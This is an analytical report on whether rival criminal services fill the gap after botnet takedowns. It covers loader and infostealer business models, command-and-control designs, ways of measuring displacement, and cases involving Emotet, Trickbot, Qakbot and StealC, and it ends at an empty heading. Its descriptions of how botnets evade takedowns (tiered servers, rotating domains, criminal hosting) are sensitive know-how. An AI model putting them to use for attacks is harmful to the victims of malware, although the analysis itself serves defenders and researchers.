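# Displacement after botnet takedowns: whether rivals fill the gap, and whether AI agents would

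## How botnets earn money and what a takedown removes

A botnet is a network of infected devices that one person or group controls over the internet, usually without the owners' knowledge. Criminals use botnets to send spam, steal passwords, flood websites with traffic and install ransomware, which encrypts a victim's files so that the attacker can demand money to unlock them. In a takedown, police forces or technology companies cut a botnet's communications, seize its servers or arrest the people behind it. This can stop a criminal service overnight, but in the following months the operators may rebuild, their customers may move to a competitor, or a competitor may take over the infected machines. It is also unclear whether other AI agents would soon replace a large population of agents that someone removed.

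For botnets, a good deal depends on how the criminals make their money. Most of them make it by selling to other criminals.

### From a spam email to a ransom demand

The chain often begins with an email. The group behind Emotet, a malware operation discovered in 2014, automatically sent emails disguised as invoices, shipping notices or news about COVID-19, according to *World’s most dangerous malware EMOTET disrupted through global action* (2021), a statement from Eurojust and Europol, the EU's agencies for judicial and police cooperation. Each email had a Word document attached or linked, which prompted the reader to "enable macros", or let small programs inside the document run. Doing so installed Emotet.

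Emotet was a loader, malware whose main job is to install other malware, often for paying customers. To make money, a loader's operator has to work out which of many thousands of infected computers are worth something, and then find a buyer. Microsoft's *StealC and Amadey* (2026) reports that Amadey, a loader that criminals have rented since at least 2018, sends back the computer's name, its Windows version, its network domain, its antivirus products and whether the user has administrator rights. Those details help the operator tell company networks, where the ransom money is, from home laptops.

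Some buyers deal directly with the loader's operator. Trend Micro (2021), a security company, reported that ransomware groups that paid for access through Emotet could choose which victims to infect further. Other buyers go through initial access brokers. These middlemen buy access in bulk, test that it works, look up the victim's size in company records and resell the best of it for thousands of dollars, according to *Ransomware, extortion and the cyber crime ecosystem*, a 2023 white paper by Britain's National Cyber Security Centre and National Crime Agency. A loader's operators can also take a share of the ransom. The U.S. Department of Justice's *Qakbot Malware Disrupted in International Cyber Takedown* cites evidence that the administrators of Qakbot, another large loader, collected fees on about $58 million in ransoms between October 2021 and April 2023.

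Once a ransomware group has access, it moves through the rest of the network. The DFIR Report's *Emotet Strikes Again* (2022) reconstructs a case from June 2022. A user double-clicked a shortcut file, which ran hidden commands and downloaded Emotet. Over the next eight days, the intruder mapped the network, spread from machine to machine with Cobalt Strike (a tool made for security testing), copied data out and launched Quantum ransomware across the whole domain. In October 2020, The DFIR Report described a faster attack, which went from a phishing email to ransomware across a network in five hours.

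A "ransomware group" is often two parties as well. In ransomware-as-a-service, developers supply the encrypting software and a website for leaking stolen files, while an affiliate finds the victim and carries out the attack. According to the NCSC and National Crime Agency, developers took about 45 per cent of the ransom until competition among them drove their share down. The agencies also stress that most attacks are opportunistic. Criminals gather access in bulk and sort through it later, and few victims pay. An affiliate therefore needs a steady supply of new victims and has little reason to care which loader provides them.

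### How operators control infected machines

Infected machines need instructions, which the operator sends from a command-and-control server. This computer also collects what the machines send back.

The Amadey malware contacts its server, and the reply sets how long it should wait between commands. Microsoft's analysis found that it then sends an encrypted description of the machine and begins to receive numbered commands, one of which means "download a program from this address and run it". Whoever controls the server can therefore install almost anything on the machine. This is why a botnet can be rented out, and why police who capture a server can sometimes send a command of their own.

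Operators know this and protect their servers. *Identification and Disruption of QakBot Infrastructure* (2023), an advisory from the American cybersecurity agency CISA and the FBI, describes three tiers in the Qakbot botnet. Its administrators used some infected computers as "supernodes", which passed messages between ordinary victims and a second tier of servers. The second tier concealed a third, from which the administrators controlled the botnet. In mid-June 2023 investigators counted 853 supernodes in 63 countries, and the set kept changing, so blocking a few would have achieved very little. The administrators also leased servers from hosting companies that ignore complaints and refuse to work with police. Other operators program their malware to generate new domain names constantly, so that blocking old ones does not cut the connection. *Marked for Disruption* (Ife, Shen and colleagues,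 2021) lists this among several common defences.

### Renting malware and buying infections

Many criminals who use malware have never written any. Under malware-as-a-service, one group builds and maintains the software and others rent it. According to *Infostealers*, a paper published by Virus Bulletin, a subscriber gets a working copy of the malware, a control panel and direct support from the seller, all for a limited period. Otto (2026) reported in *International operation dismantles malware networks, exposes 6.4 million stolen credentials* that the three kits police in nine countries targeted in November 2026 came from this market.

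The Emotet group ran its own infrastructure and sold access to infected machines. Customers who rent Amadey often run their own servers, order their own versions of the malware and organise their own campaigns, according to the security company ESET (2026), which tracked them for three years. "Amadey" is therefore closer to a brand of software used by many small botnets, and removing it requires finding each customer's servers as well as the seller's.

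Pay-per-install customers buy infections from a provider, which installs the customer's program on as many machines as the payment covers. The provider may infect those machines itself or pay affiliates to do so. Caballero, Grier and colleagues infiltrated four such services between August 2010 and February 2011 for *Measuring Pay-per-Install*. A thousand installations cost $100 to $180 in the most sought-after countries, such as the United States and Britain, and $7 to $8 in the cheapest, mostly in Asia. The operators of 12 of the 20 most widespread malware families at the time bought infections this way.

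At those prices, an operator who lost 10,000 American machines could have replaced them for $1,000 to $1,800. Caballero and colleagues also concluded that infections were cheap enough for operators to rebuild from scratch after a takedown. The figures are more than fifteen years old and are a poor guide to prices today. The infections were also lower in quality than the prices suggest, because providers put several customers' programs on the same machine, and each extra program made the owner more likely to notice and clean it up.

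### Spam botnets, infostealers and booters

Loaders sell a way in. Other criminal services sell other things, and a takedown hits them differently.

A spam botnet earns money from the messages its machines send, so it needs many machines that stay infected and online. In 2010, the operators of spam botnets, including Rustock and Grum, were among the customers of pay-per-install services.

An infostealer copies passwords, cookies and other credentials for resale, and may need the machine only briefly. StealC, the infostealer that Amadey's customers often install, can delete itself after sending off the data it gathers. Sellers offer the data from each machine as a "log". Microsoft puts the usual price at $10 to $50, or $100 or more for logs that hold bank or corporate accounts, though some markets charge as little as $2. Stolen cookies are valuable because they can let a buyer into an account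 without the second login step that many companies require. Some buyers break into a company within two or three days, while other logs go unused for months. Seizing an infostealer's servers doesn't disable the passwords already sold, which keep working until somebody changes them.

Infostealers have also taken some business from loaders. By 2023 the NCSC and National Crime Agency considered loaders less common than in the early years of the ransomware boom, because stolen credentials and unpatched devices offered an easier way in. The infostealer StealC can also install further malware, and the loader Amadey can also steal passwords, so the labels describe only a program's main function.

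A booter is a website that sells denial-of-service attacks, which flood a target with traffic until it stops responding. The customer pays and enters the target's address, which requires no skill. Some booters draw their traffic from botnets and others from rented or badly configured servers, but the customer never gets access to an infected machine. The business depends on a website that people can find and a name they trust to deliver.

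### What each kind of takedown reaches

A takedown can remove the operators, the control servers, the infected machines or the customers' trust in the service, and it may remove one without removing the others.

The mildest method is to cut communication between the operators and the infected machines. Defenders can have a botnet's domain names redirected to their own server (sinkholing) or get hosting companies to disconnect the operators' servers. Microsoft used court orders, domain seizures and notices to providers against StealC and Amadey in June 2026. The effect depends partly on the malware. StealC shuts itself down if it cannot register with its server, so a new infection does no harm if its server address no longer works. A loader that stays on the machine and keeps trying to connect is more dangerous, because the operators may find a way to reach it again.

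Taking over the control servers goes further. Police enter the operators' system and redirect the infected machines to police-run servers. From there they may be able to send an uninstall command, as the FBI did with Qakbot. That command removed only Qakbot and left any other malware on the computers, as the U.S. Department of Justice acknowledged. It also didn't prevent users from opening another malicious attachment.

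Seizing hardware removes servers permanently, but only the ones that investigators find. Otto reported that, after the seizures of June 2026, police dismantled another 102 servers tied to StealC in November, so either the first action missed some or somebody had set up new ones.

Arrest is the only method that removes the operators. Ife and colleagues see the lack of arrests as the basic weakness of takedowns, because operators who escape prosecution can revive the botnet and make it harder to disrupt the next time. Many operators live in countries that will not extradite them. Even when police make arrests, outsiders may not know whether they caught the leaders or the hired help. Trend Micro raised this question about Emotet.

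| Method | Operators | Control servers | Infected machines | Customers' trust |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cutting communications | No | Cut off, perhaps still in the operators' hands | Still infected, without orders | Only through the outage |
| Taking over control servers | No | Yes | Still infected, now under police control | Yes, if police find customer records |
| Seizing hardware | No | Yes, those that police find | Still infected, without orders | Yes, if police find customer records |
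| Arrest | Yes, those within reach | No | No | Probably |
| Uninstall command | No | No | Yes, for that malware only | Only through the lost machines |

Trust is the hardest of the four to measure. A criminal who rents a service has to believe that it will keep running and that the operator will not expose him. Police have started to undermine that trust directly. After the action against Emotet, Dutch police posted messages on criminal forums, one of which read, "Everyone makes mistakes. We’re waiting for yours." *Global cyber strike disrupts SocGholish, Amadey, and StealC malware networks*, a news page from the international police campaign Operation Endgame, reports that police seized a customer database kept by the operator of Smokeloader, a pay-per-install botnet, and used it to track the customers down. Some faced arrest or a house search, while others got a visit and a talk.

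Customers who stop trusting one criminal service may switch to another rather than leave crime. The NCSC and National Crime Agency give the example of DarkSide, a ransomware brand that collapsed after American authorities seized the cryptocurrency of the affiliate who had attacked the Colonial Pipeline, a major fuel pipeline. They say police action made the service unpopular, "with affiliates switching to other brands".

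Even a takedown that combined all five methods would leave most of the buyers at large and plenty of machines to infect. Months after Microsoft issued patches for its Exchange mail servers in February 2023, about 10 per cent of the servers observed, some 700 machines and most of them in businesses, still lacked them. The software is also easy to get. Criminals have leaked the code of several infostealers onto public websites, and the source code of one ransomware program, Dharma, went on sale for as little as $2,000. A rival could therefore still find customers, vulnerable machines and software after a takedown.

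## What counts as displacement and how to measure it

Rivals that could fill the gap left by a takedown don't necessarily do so. Criminologists have studied the same problem in street crime since the 1970s. When police clear drug dealers off a corner, critics argue that the dealers have only moved to the next one. Criminologists call this displacement, and their methods for studying it apply to botnets better than their findings do.

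### Displacement and diffusion of benefits

*Analyzing Crime Displacement and Diffusion* (Guerette, 2009), a guide for American police, defines displacement as the relocation of crime "as a result of some crime prevention initiative". A burglar who moves to another town to live with his sister will probably burgle houses there, but this isn't displacement, because no crime prevention initiative caused him to move.

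Guerette lists five forms of displacement. Offenders can move to another place, wait for another time, choose another kind of target, change their method or switch to another offence. If a town puts locked gates on the alleys behind its houses, burglars might start using the front door (method), break into shops (target) or rob people in the street (offence). A ransomware affiliate who loses a loader can similarly rent another loader, buy stolen passwords or give up ransomware for card fraud.

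Some criminologists add a sixth form, offender displacement, in which new people take over from those police arrested. Guerette calls this replacement, because the newcomers were not adapting to anything. Investigators who watch only the old offenders will notice displacement but miss replacement, so the difference should matter to them, though it may not matter to victims.

An intervention may be worthwhile even if some crime moves elsewhere. If an area has 100 fewer crimes and its neighbour has 50 more, there are still 50 fewer crimes overall. Criminologists call displacement benign when offenders turn to less serious crimes, as when robbers turn to petty theft, and malign when they turn to more serious ones.

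Crime can also fall beyond an intervention's direct target, which is called diffusion of benefits. Guerette suggests that offenders may overestimate their risk because they do not know how far a crackdown extends, or they may decide that the remaining opportunities are not worth the effort. After police closed streets and patrolled heavily around a prostitution market in London, researchers found little evidence that the women had moved elsewhere. Many had taken up the work because it was an easy way to make money, and they gave it up when it stopped being easy. A botnet takedown could have a similar effect if customers of other services heard that police had a customer list and worried that they were next.

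### How often crime moves

In *Assessing the Extent of Crime Displacement and Diffusion of Benefits* (2009), Guerette and Bowers reviewed evaluations of situational prevention, which makes a particular crime harder, riskier or less rewarding, for example with better locks. Of the more than 200 evaluations they started with, 102 included tests for displacement or diffusion, often several each, for a total of 572. Two reviewers independently recorded whether each result was consistent with either.

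| What might change | Tests | Displacement | Diffusion of benefits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Place | 272 | 23% | 37% |
| Offence | 140 | 26% | 16% |
| Target | 80 | 33% | 24% |
| Method | 49 | 22% | 12% |
| Time | 31 | 36% | 16% |
| All | 572 | 26% | 27% |

Guerette concludes from the totals that displacement and diffusion are equally likely, but that conclusion depends heavily on the tests for changes of place. In the other 300 tests, displacement appeared in 28 per cent and diffusion in 17 per cent. A botnet's customers seldom have to go anywhere, so changes of method, target and offence are the closer comparison.

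The 26 per cent is the share of tests that found any displacement, not the share of crime that moved. Guerette and Bowers could compare the rise in crime in the new place with the fall in the old one in only 13 of the studies, and had too little data to compare amounts for other kinds of displacement. Where crime did move, the rise was generally smaller than the fall. Guerette adds that many of the underlying evaluations had weak designs, and treats the percentages as a rough guide.

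The review left out targeted policing, which is more like a takedown than a new lock is. *Spatial displacement and diffusion* (Bowers and colleagues, 2011) combined 16 studies of policing focused on particular places and found diffusion at least as likely as displacement. *Displacement of crime and diffusion of crime control benefits* (Telep and colleagues, 2014) collected 43 studies of areas larger than a crime hot spot and found that displacement was uncommon there too.

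All of these figures may be too low. Weisburd and Green (1995) argued in *Measuring Immediate Spatial Displacement* that researchers usually design studies to detect a programme's main effect, which makes the studies poor at detecting displacement. Local crime figures are also unlikely to capture some offenders who change crimes, such as a thief who takes up internet fraud, one of Guerette's examples.

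There are better reasons to doubt that the findings apply to botnets. Guerette expects more displacement when offenders are strongly motivated, know of alternatives and have some nearby. A casual shoplifter who can no longer steal from the local supermarket probably won't travel to a distant one. A ransomware affiliate carries out attacks for a living, may already know several suppliers and can contact another online. By Guerette's criteria, displacement should be more common among botnet customers than among shoplifters. But botnet customers still need time to learn a new tool and find a seller who won't cheat them, so some attacks may never happen.

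### Resurgence, migration, takeover and newcomers

Criminologists who study displacement mostly ask what the offenders did next. After a botnet takedown, researchers also have to track customers, rivals and thousands of infected computers, and "the botnet came back" can describe at least four different events.

| Outcome | What happens | Evidence that would show it |
|---|---|---|
| Resurgence | The same operators restore the service, perhaps under a new name | Code, encryption keys or payment accounts in common with the old service |
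| Customer migration | Customers of the removed service buy from another one | A known customer's malware arriving through a different supplier |
| Takeover of machines | A rival gains control of computers that the removed botnet had infected | The same computers contacting the rival's servers |
| Entry by newcomers | A new group starts a service of the same kind | A new service with no link to the old operators or existing rivals |

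Customer migration is the clearest case of displacement. In resurgence, the operators may change their servers or methods, which a criminologist could also count as displacement, but no rival has gained anything. Entry by newcomers is what Guerette calls replacement. A takeover of machines is harder to classify, since the rival might have infected the same computers anyway. Many infected machines already carry several criminals' programs, so finding a rival's malware on one after a takedown proves little unless someone had checked that machine beforehand.

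Several of these can happen after one takedown, and the usual data do not separate them. Ife and colleagues followed three malware operations through takedowns in 2015 and 2016. They added up all the activity under each malware family's name and did not try to identify the operators behind it. If downloads of Dridex, a program that steals banking details, recover after a takedown, the old group may be responsible, or an independent one using the same malware.

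### What a niche is

People who expect gaps to refill often speak of an empty niche. The term "niche" comes from ecology, where Joseph Grinnell used it in 1917 to describe the conditions in which a Californian bird could live. G. Evelyn Hutchinson defined it more exactly in 1957 by treating every condition that affects a species, such as temperature, moisture and the size of its food, as an axis on a graph. The species' fundamental niche is the region of that graph in which it could survive indefinitely, and its realized niche is the smaller region it occupies when competitors are present.

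Joseph Connell showed the difference in a 1961 study of barnacles on a Scottish shore. When he removed *Balanus*, a smaller barnacle, *Chthamalus*, survived lower down the shore, where *Balanus* normally crowds it out. *Balanus* gains less from the removal of *Chthamalus*, because it dries out on the higher rocks where *Chthamalus* lives. Removing a competitor therefore helps only species that can live in the space it vacates.

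For botnets, a niche is the demand, resources and working conditions that sustain a certain kind of service, whoever runs it. A loader's niche includes ransomware groups willing to pay, computers it can infect and hosting companies that ignore complaints. A niche is refilled when rivals or newcomers restore the function of the service that was removed.

The ecological niche is an imperfect metaphor for the gap a takedown leaves. Hutchinson's niche belongs to a particular species, so ecologists disagree about whether a niche can be empty, whereas the botnet version assumes that it can. Connell's barnacle experiment left the rocks and tides unchanged, but a takedown may change the conditions by frightening customers or exposing the company that hosted the servers. Criminals, unlike barnacles, can also see what happened to a competitor and decide to do something else.

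Researchers should also define the niche before they count anything, because the definition can change what they conclude about a takedown. By 2023, for instance, infostealers had taken some of the loaders' business. If the niche is "installing malware for other criminals", it had shrunk, but if it is "getting ransomware groups into company networks", infostealers had filled part of it.

### The weighted displacement quotient

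*Measuring the Geographical Displacement and Diffusion of Benefit Effects* (Bowers and Johnson, 2003) introduced a simple measure called the weighted displacement quotient (WDQ). It uses crime counts from three areas, before and after an intervention. The target area is where police acted, and the displacement area is where crime would most plausibly move. The control area is similar but unaffected by the intervention or displaced crime, so its counts indicate what would have happened without the intervention.

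For a botnet takedown, the target is the removed service and its rivals take the place of the displacement area. With T for the target, R for the rivals and C for the control, and with 0 and 1 marking the periods before and after, the formula is:

WDQ = (R₁/C₁ − R₀/C₀) / (T₁/C₁ − T₀/C₀)

Suppose the removed service falls from 100 infections a day to 20, its rivals together rise from 100 to 140, and the control stays at 200. The rivals' ratio to the control rises from 0.5 to 0.7, and the removed service's ratio falls from 0.5 to 0.1.

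WDQ = (0.7 − 0.5) / (0.1 − 0.5) = 0.2 / −0.4 = −0.5

A negative result indicates displacement. A result of −0.5 means that the rivals' increase was half the size of the target's reduction, and a result below −1 means that the rivals gained more than the target lost. A positive result indicates diffusion of benefits, provided that crime in the target fell.

Guerette gives a real example of diffusion, from a neighbourhood project in Lancashire, England. Crimes fell from 207 to 110 in the neighbourhood and from 178 to 157 in the area around it, while the control went from 308 to 318. The WDQ is about 0.26, so for every 100 crimes that the project prevented in the neighbourhood, there were another 26 or so fewer next door. (Guerette's guide prints 0.411, which is an arithmetical slip.)

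The refill ratio is the rivals' gain above their forecast divided by the removed service's loss below its forecast. In the invented example, the control stayed flat, so the forecast for both is 100. The rivals gained 40 and the removed service lost 80, so the ratio is 40/80, or 0.5. When the forecast comes from the control, the refill ratio is the WDQ with its sign reversed, because multiplying the top and bottom of the WDQ by C₁ turns each part into the actual figure minus the earlier figure scaled by the control's growth. Unlike the WDQ, the refill ratio also works without a control, because researchers can base the forecast on something else, such as each service's own earlier trend.

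A great deal depends on that forecast. Here are the same figures for the removed service (100 to 20) and its rivals (100 to 140), with three different controls:

| Control, before and after | Forecast for each | Removed service's loss | Rivals' gain | Refill ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 200 to 160 | 80 | 60 | 60 | 1.0 |
| 200 to 200 | 100 | 80 | 40 | 0.5 |
| 200 to 240 | 120 | 100 | 20 | 0.2 |

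If the whole market was shrinking, the rivals replaced everything that police removed. If it was growing, they replaced a fifth.

Researchers studying street crime can use distance to choose a control area. Offenders prefer places they know, so displaced crime is fairly unlikely to reach a similar estate on the far side of the city. In *Using the Weighted Displacement Quotient To Explore Crime Displacement*, Cahill (2011) studied public housing that Milwaukee and Washington were rebuilding. Cahill looked for displaced crime in rings up to 2,000 feet from each site and used other similar developments as controls.

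Any online service similar enough to serve as a control is also one that the customers could move to, since distance does not keep them away. Suppose that half of the 40 displaced infections in the example go to the control, so that it rises from 200 to 220 and the rivals reach only 120. The true refill is still 40 out of 80, but the formula now gives a WDQ of −0.11 because it counts the 20 infections that moved to the control as market growth. A service that the customers would never use avoids this problem but may respond to quite different conditions. For example, a spam botnet is a poor guide to how a loader would have changed without the takedown.

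Cahill also cautions that the WDQ is only descriptive. Bowers and Johnson meant it to identify possible displacement, and it does not show how many crimes moved. In Milwaukee, Cahill's quotients indicated displacement in some areas and periods but not in others. The WDQ is least reliable when crime in the target area barely changed, because the formula then divides by a number close to zero.

### Why rising market shares prove nothing

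Security companies often publish rankings or market shares instead of counts, and these can make rivals appear to fill the gap after a takedown even when they have not grown. Suppose there are 100 infections, 40 belonging to one service and 20 to each of three rivals. If police remove the first service and the rivals keep the same number of infections, each rival's share rises from 20 to 33 per cent because the total has fallen to 60.

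The shares would look the same even if the rivals had filled the gap. If they replaced half of the lost infections, each would have about 27 out of 80, which is 33 per cent. If they replaced all of them, each would have 33 out of 100. In this example, only the counts can distinguish between no replacement, half replacement and full replacement.

### StealC's decline before the seizure

Counts can also mislead if a service was already growing or shrinking. For example, the developer of the infostealer StealC began renting it out in January 2023 for about $300 a month and was still releasing new versions in May 2026. According to Eurojust's *Operation Endgame continues* (2026), authorities acted against the malware between 15 and 19 June. They announced the operation on 24 June.

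By then StealC had already lost most of its business. SpyCloud, a security company that recovers stolen data from criminals, reports in *Peers Held, StealC Didn’t* that infections peaked in January 2026, at nearly 14,000 victims in a day and a seven-day average of about 9,500. Infections then fell steeply through February and March. By the time of the seizure they were more than 90 per cent below the peak, averaging 389 a day before 24 June. They averaged 162 a day afterwards.

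Nearly all of the 98 per cent fall between January and July came before the seizure, so comparing only those two months would wrongly credit the police with all of it.

SpyCloud offers two explanations for the earlier decline. Competitors had released newer and stealthier infostealers, including a rewritten version of Vidar, and StealC's control panel had security flaws. In January the security company CyberArk disclosed one flaw that exposed details of the operation and of one of its customers. Researchers at Proofpoint and IBM found another that let outsiders plant a program on a StealC server. SpyCloud thinks criminals probably used it to steal from StealC's customers before the developers fixed it in February. The largest drop in infections came at about the same time. Customers who left then may well have gone to a rival, but the June takedown did not displace them.

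SpyCloud still believes that the takedown worked, because StealC infections fell further after 24 June while four other infostealers stayed near or above their earlier levels. This is fair evidence that something affected StealC in particular and not the whole market, but much weaker evidence of how much the takedown achieved. StealC infections fell by 227 a day, from 389 to 162, but SpyCloud estimates that the disruption had prevented only about 900 infections by 5 July, or roughly 80 a day. SpyCloud apparently assumes that infections would have kept falling without the takedown.

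SpyCloud also split the data at 24 June, which counted several days after the seizures as "before" and would make the effect look smaller than it was. The latest daily counts were in single figures, and if some of the stolen data had yet to reach the company, the effect would look larger than it was. An interrupted time series, which estimates the earlier trend and then tests for a break from it, would partly address these problems, but it needs a longer run of data after the takedown.

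The four rivals can't serve as a control for measuring displacement either, because StealC's customers would have moved to them. SpyCloud writes that demand for stolen logins moves to "whichever family is up next". That may be right, but a larger competitor's ordinary fluctuations could easily hide a few hundred extra infections a day. SpyCloud reports the rivals' levels relative to their own past and makes no forecast for them, so nobody can calculate a refill ratio from its figures.

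### The second StealC seizure

Otto reported 102 more StealC servers in November 2026 but did not establish whether police had missed them in June. *European authorities take down SteaIC malware servers for second time this year* (Martin, 2026) describes a "rebuilt network", which German investigators traced to Virtualine, a hosting provider that catered to criminals. So somebody had set StealC up again within five months of the June seizure.

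It is less clear who did so. StealC's customers buy an installer and set up their own control panels, according to the non-profit Shadowserver Foundation's *StealC Historical Bot Infection Special Report* (2026), published after the June action. So the new servers might have belonged to the developer, to former customers who still had the software, or to both. Only the developer's return would clearly be resurgence. Arrests or charges would have helped to settle the question, but police made no arrests in November and brought no charges.

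The seizure also doesn't show that StealC had recovered its business, because a server counts the same whether it controls ten computers or ten thousand. Police found about 6.4 million stolen credentials from more than 40,000 victims, but these came from StealC and two other malware operations combined, and Martin does not report when the thefts took place. Judging the recovery would require StealC's daily infections from July to November, from the same source and by the same method as the spring figures.

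### What security companies can see

Security companies supply most of the data on botnets, and each sees only part of the activity. For StealC, their counts differ widely. SpyCloud found about 420,000 victims in the first half of 2026. Shadowserver received data from Dutch police that covered almost a full year, from July 2025 to mid-June 2026, but contained only 352,906 computer names. Microsoft linked StealC and Amadey together to more than 140,000 infected devices in the first two weeks of May. That is about 10,000 a day, while SpyCloud was counting a few hundred StealC victims.

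Some of this is a matter of definition. SpyCloud counts only infections that succeeded in sending out stolen data, while many of Microsoft's devices may have had Amadey and not StealC. SpyCloud may also have been recovering a smaller share of StealC's stolen data by May, a possibility the published figures can't rule out. In that case, the decline was less severe than its chart suggests. Even within Shadowserver's data, the total depends on the unit. The data include 384,781 hardware identifiers but only 364,057 internet addresses, since several infected computers can share an address.

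Malware families are also hard to compare because SpyCloud's charts include only records that give a time of infection. Those make up 99 per cent of the records for StealC and Vidar, but 68 per cent for LummaC2 and 66 per cent for Rhadamanthys, two of the rivals in its comparison. If the missing records followed a different pattern, the rivals may not have been as steady as they looked. SpyCloud also takes part in takedowns and sells protection against stolen credentials, so it has a commercial interest both in showing that takedowns work and in warning that the danger remains.

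Antivirus data also miss some infections. Ife and colleagues used download records from 12 million Symantec customers who had agreed to share them, and sampled one day a week. The sample left out computers that had no antivirus program or used a competitor's, and these may well be easier to infect. The researchers also saw very little of Dyre, a banking malware operation whose operators were arrested in Moscow in November 2015. They suspected that Dyre changed its files too quickly for antivirus programs to keep up, or that Symantec's sensors had missed it.

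Inconsistent malware names also make displacement harder to measure. Antivirus companies often give the same malware different names, and can take months or years to recognise a malicious file. Ife and colleagues waited three to four years before analysing their data, so that the companies had time to update their labels. An analyst who reports a few weeks after a takedown has to rely on the early labels. If the old operators return with altered code, their infections may at first go uncounted or appear under a new name, and their return will look like a successful takedown followed by the arrival of a newcomer.

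## When the same operators return: Trickbot, Emotet, Qakbot and DanaBot

When a loader appears a few months after a takedown, police need to know whether it belongs to a rival or to the old group. Arresting the operators could stop the old group from returning, but it would achieve much less if any competent group could take its place. Trickbot, Emotet, Qakbot and DanaBot all came back in some form after takedowns between 2020 and 2025, and it isn't clear that police had caught the leaders in any of these cases.

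### Trickbot

After the Moscow arrests of 2015, a lack of prosecutions let the group behind Dyre re-form and lay the foundations of Trickbot, according to an American indictment described in Dark Reading's *Trickbot Comes Up With a New Set of Tricks*. Trickbot began by stealing banking logins. Its operators later rented out access to the infected machines, and it became one of the main ways Ryuk ransomware reached its victims.

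In October 2020, US Cyber Command (part of the American military), Microsoft and a security group for the financial industry tried to shut Trickbot down. They disrupted all of its control servers, according to *TrickBot operators slowly abandon the botnet and replace it with Emotet* (2022). But the operators were still free and the computers were still infected. The operators sent new spam to regain control of the machines and slowly rebuilt the botnet. The sources used here don't date the first new spam campaign, so it is unclear whether Trickbot was ever inactive for long.

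The rebuilt botnet seems to have been less active, though the evidence is indirect. Dark Reading describes only occasional campaigns during 2021. Trickbot's operators put codes in each new build to see which campaigns worked, and the security company Intel 471 used those codes to follow the botnet. It counted eight updates in November 2021, three in December and none after 28 December. Those figures measure how much work the operators were doing, and a botnet with few updates can still control many computers.

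Arrests probably don't explain why the Trickbot updates stopped. American prosecutors charged a Latvian member of the group in June 2021, and South Korean officials arrested a Russian suspected of being one of its developers that September. The group had as many as 400 people by one estimate, and it kept releasing new builds after both events. Intel 471 thought it more likely that the operators had switched to better tools because security products had become good at detecting Trickbot.

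One of those tools was Bazar, a stealthier loader and backdoor that shared some of Trickbot's techniques and servers. Its domain names were recorded on a blockchain, which made them harder for police to seize. Several criminal groups used it against valuable targets. The security company Cybereason had traced Bazar to the Trickbot group in July 2020, three months before the takedown, so the takedown can't have been the reason for developing it, though it may have given the group a reason to rely on it more.

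The ransomware business also continued, and by late 2021 Trickbot's machines were installing Conti, another ransomware program. A count of new Trickbot infections alone would have missed much of what the group was still doing.

Police returned to Trickbot more than three years after its last known update. *Operation ENDGAME Targets Initial Access Malware* (Riehle, 2025) lists it among seven kinds of malware that an international operation "neutralised" in May 2025. In 2022, Intel 471 suspected that the operators were keeping the control servers running because the remaining machines still had some value, which may explain why police still had something to act against. Riehle gives only totals for all seven (some 300 servers, 650 domains and 20 arrest warrants), so Trickbot's share could have been tiny.

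### Emotet's return through Trickbot

In January 2021, police took over the control servers of Emotet, which had infected more than 1.6 million machines. Trend Micro found no new activity afterwards, only leftover infections. It predicted that any senior members still at large would buy part of another botnet from a trusted partner, "possibly Trickbot", and start again.

On 14 November 2021, Intel 471 saw Trickbot's operators order the machines they had infected to download and run Emotet, which had been inactive for about ten months. Emotet's operators needed new machines because police had used Emotet's own servers to uninstall the malware from the old ones.

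Emotet's return can be called a resurgence if its old operators were still in charge. Intel 471 had high confidence that the Trickbot group was working closely with Emotet's operators. Researchers had long suspected that the Trickbot group was one of Emotet's largest customers, and each botnet had regularly installed the other's malware. A stranger who had obtained Emotet's code would have found it harder to get the Trickbot group's help. This evidence is circumstantial, however, and a match between old and new encryption keys or payment accounts would be more convincing.

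Emotet's return also involved cooperation, because Trickbot, a former Emotet customer, had become its supplier. The order to install Emotet came from Trickbot's own control servers, so a rival had not seized Trickbot's machines.

Displacement is harder to establish. When Emotet returned, business went back to the service that police had removed, which is the reverse of displacement. Trickbot's operators may have been displaced from their own malware. Intel 471 thought they had probably replaced it with platforms such as Emotet, but could not confirm this. It suggested two reasons, "unwanted attention" and the availability of better malware. The switch would count as displacement only if it was prompted by attention from police or companies trying to stop them. Trickbot's machines were also installing Qakbot, so the operators may instead have been renting out what was left of the botnet to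 several partners.

Dark Reading cites the security company Check Point's finding that more than 140,000 machines infected with Trickbot had started spreading Emotet. The Trickbot group may still have been making money from these same computers. But an analyst who counted infections by malware family would see Trickbot shrinking and Emotet growing, and might conclude that a rival had filled Trickbot's gap.

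Emotet's size after its return is also hard to estimate. The 140,000 machines are about 9 per cent of the earlier 1.6 million, but the earlier figure counts victims accumulated over a long period, while the later one dates from a restart. The Hacker News' *QakBot Malware* (2023) describes Emotet as an enduring threat at a lower level than before. Seven months after its return, it still caused the ransomware attack of June 2022 that The DFIR Report reconstructed.

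### Qakbot's phishing never stopped

The August 2023 takedown of Qakbot went further than Trickbot's. The FBI identified more than 700,000 computers that appeared to carry the malware, over 200,000 of them in the United States, and sent out a program to uninstall it. The U.S. Department of Justice announced the seizure of $8.6 million in cryptocurrency. Help Net Security's *Qakbot returns in fresh assault on hospitality sector* puts the number of seized servers at 52, but police did not arrest the developers.

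Talos, the security research arm of the network equipment maker Cisco, found that people linked to Qakbot had been running another phishing campaign since early August and continued it after the seizure. Their emails installed Ransom Knight, a ransomware program that they apparently rented from someone else, and Remcos, which lets an attacker control a computer remotely. Talos concluded that the FBI had disrupted the group's control servers but probably not the equipment it used to send email.

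The link to Qakbot comes from Windows shortcut files attached to the emails. A shortcut file can record details of the computer that created it, including the serial number of its drive. The number in the August files matched a machine that Talos had connected to two earlier Qakbot campaigns. Talos had moderate confidence in the link, which seems about right, because the number identifies a machine rather than the person using it, and a copy of the machine's disk could carry the same number. After Talos described this technique publicly in January 2023, the main Qakbot actors started wiping such details from their files, so it is a little strange that the August files still had them.

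Talos refers to the senders both as Qakbot "affiliates" and as the people behind Qakbot. If they were affiliates, they were customers or partners using a different product, which is closer to customer migration. If they were the operators, they had kept part of their business going without the botnet. The campaign began weeks before the seizure, so the takedown did not cause the switch, but it may have caused some of the later emails if the senders would otherwise have used them to spread Qakbot.

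Qakbot itself returned on 11 December 2023, about three and a half months after the takedown. Microsoft found a small campaign aimed at the hospitality industry, whose sender posed as an IRS employee. The version of the malware was new, so someone had continued to develop it. Selena Larson of the security company Proofpoint told The Hacker News that the campaigns were smaller than before the takedown, which still seemed to be having an effect.

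### Ransom payments after the takedown

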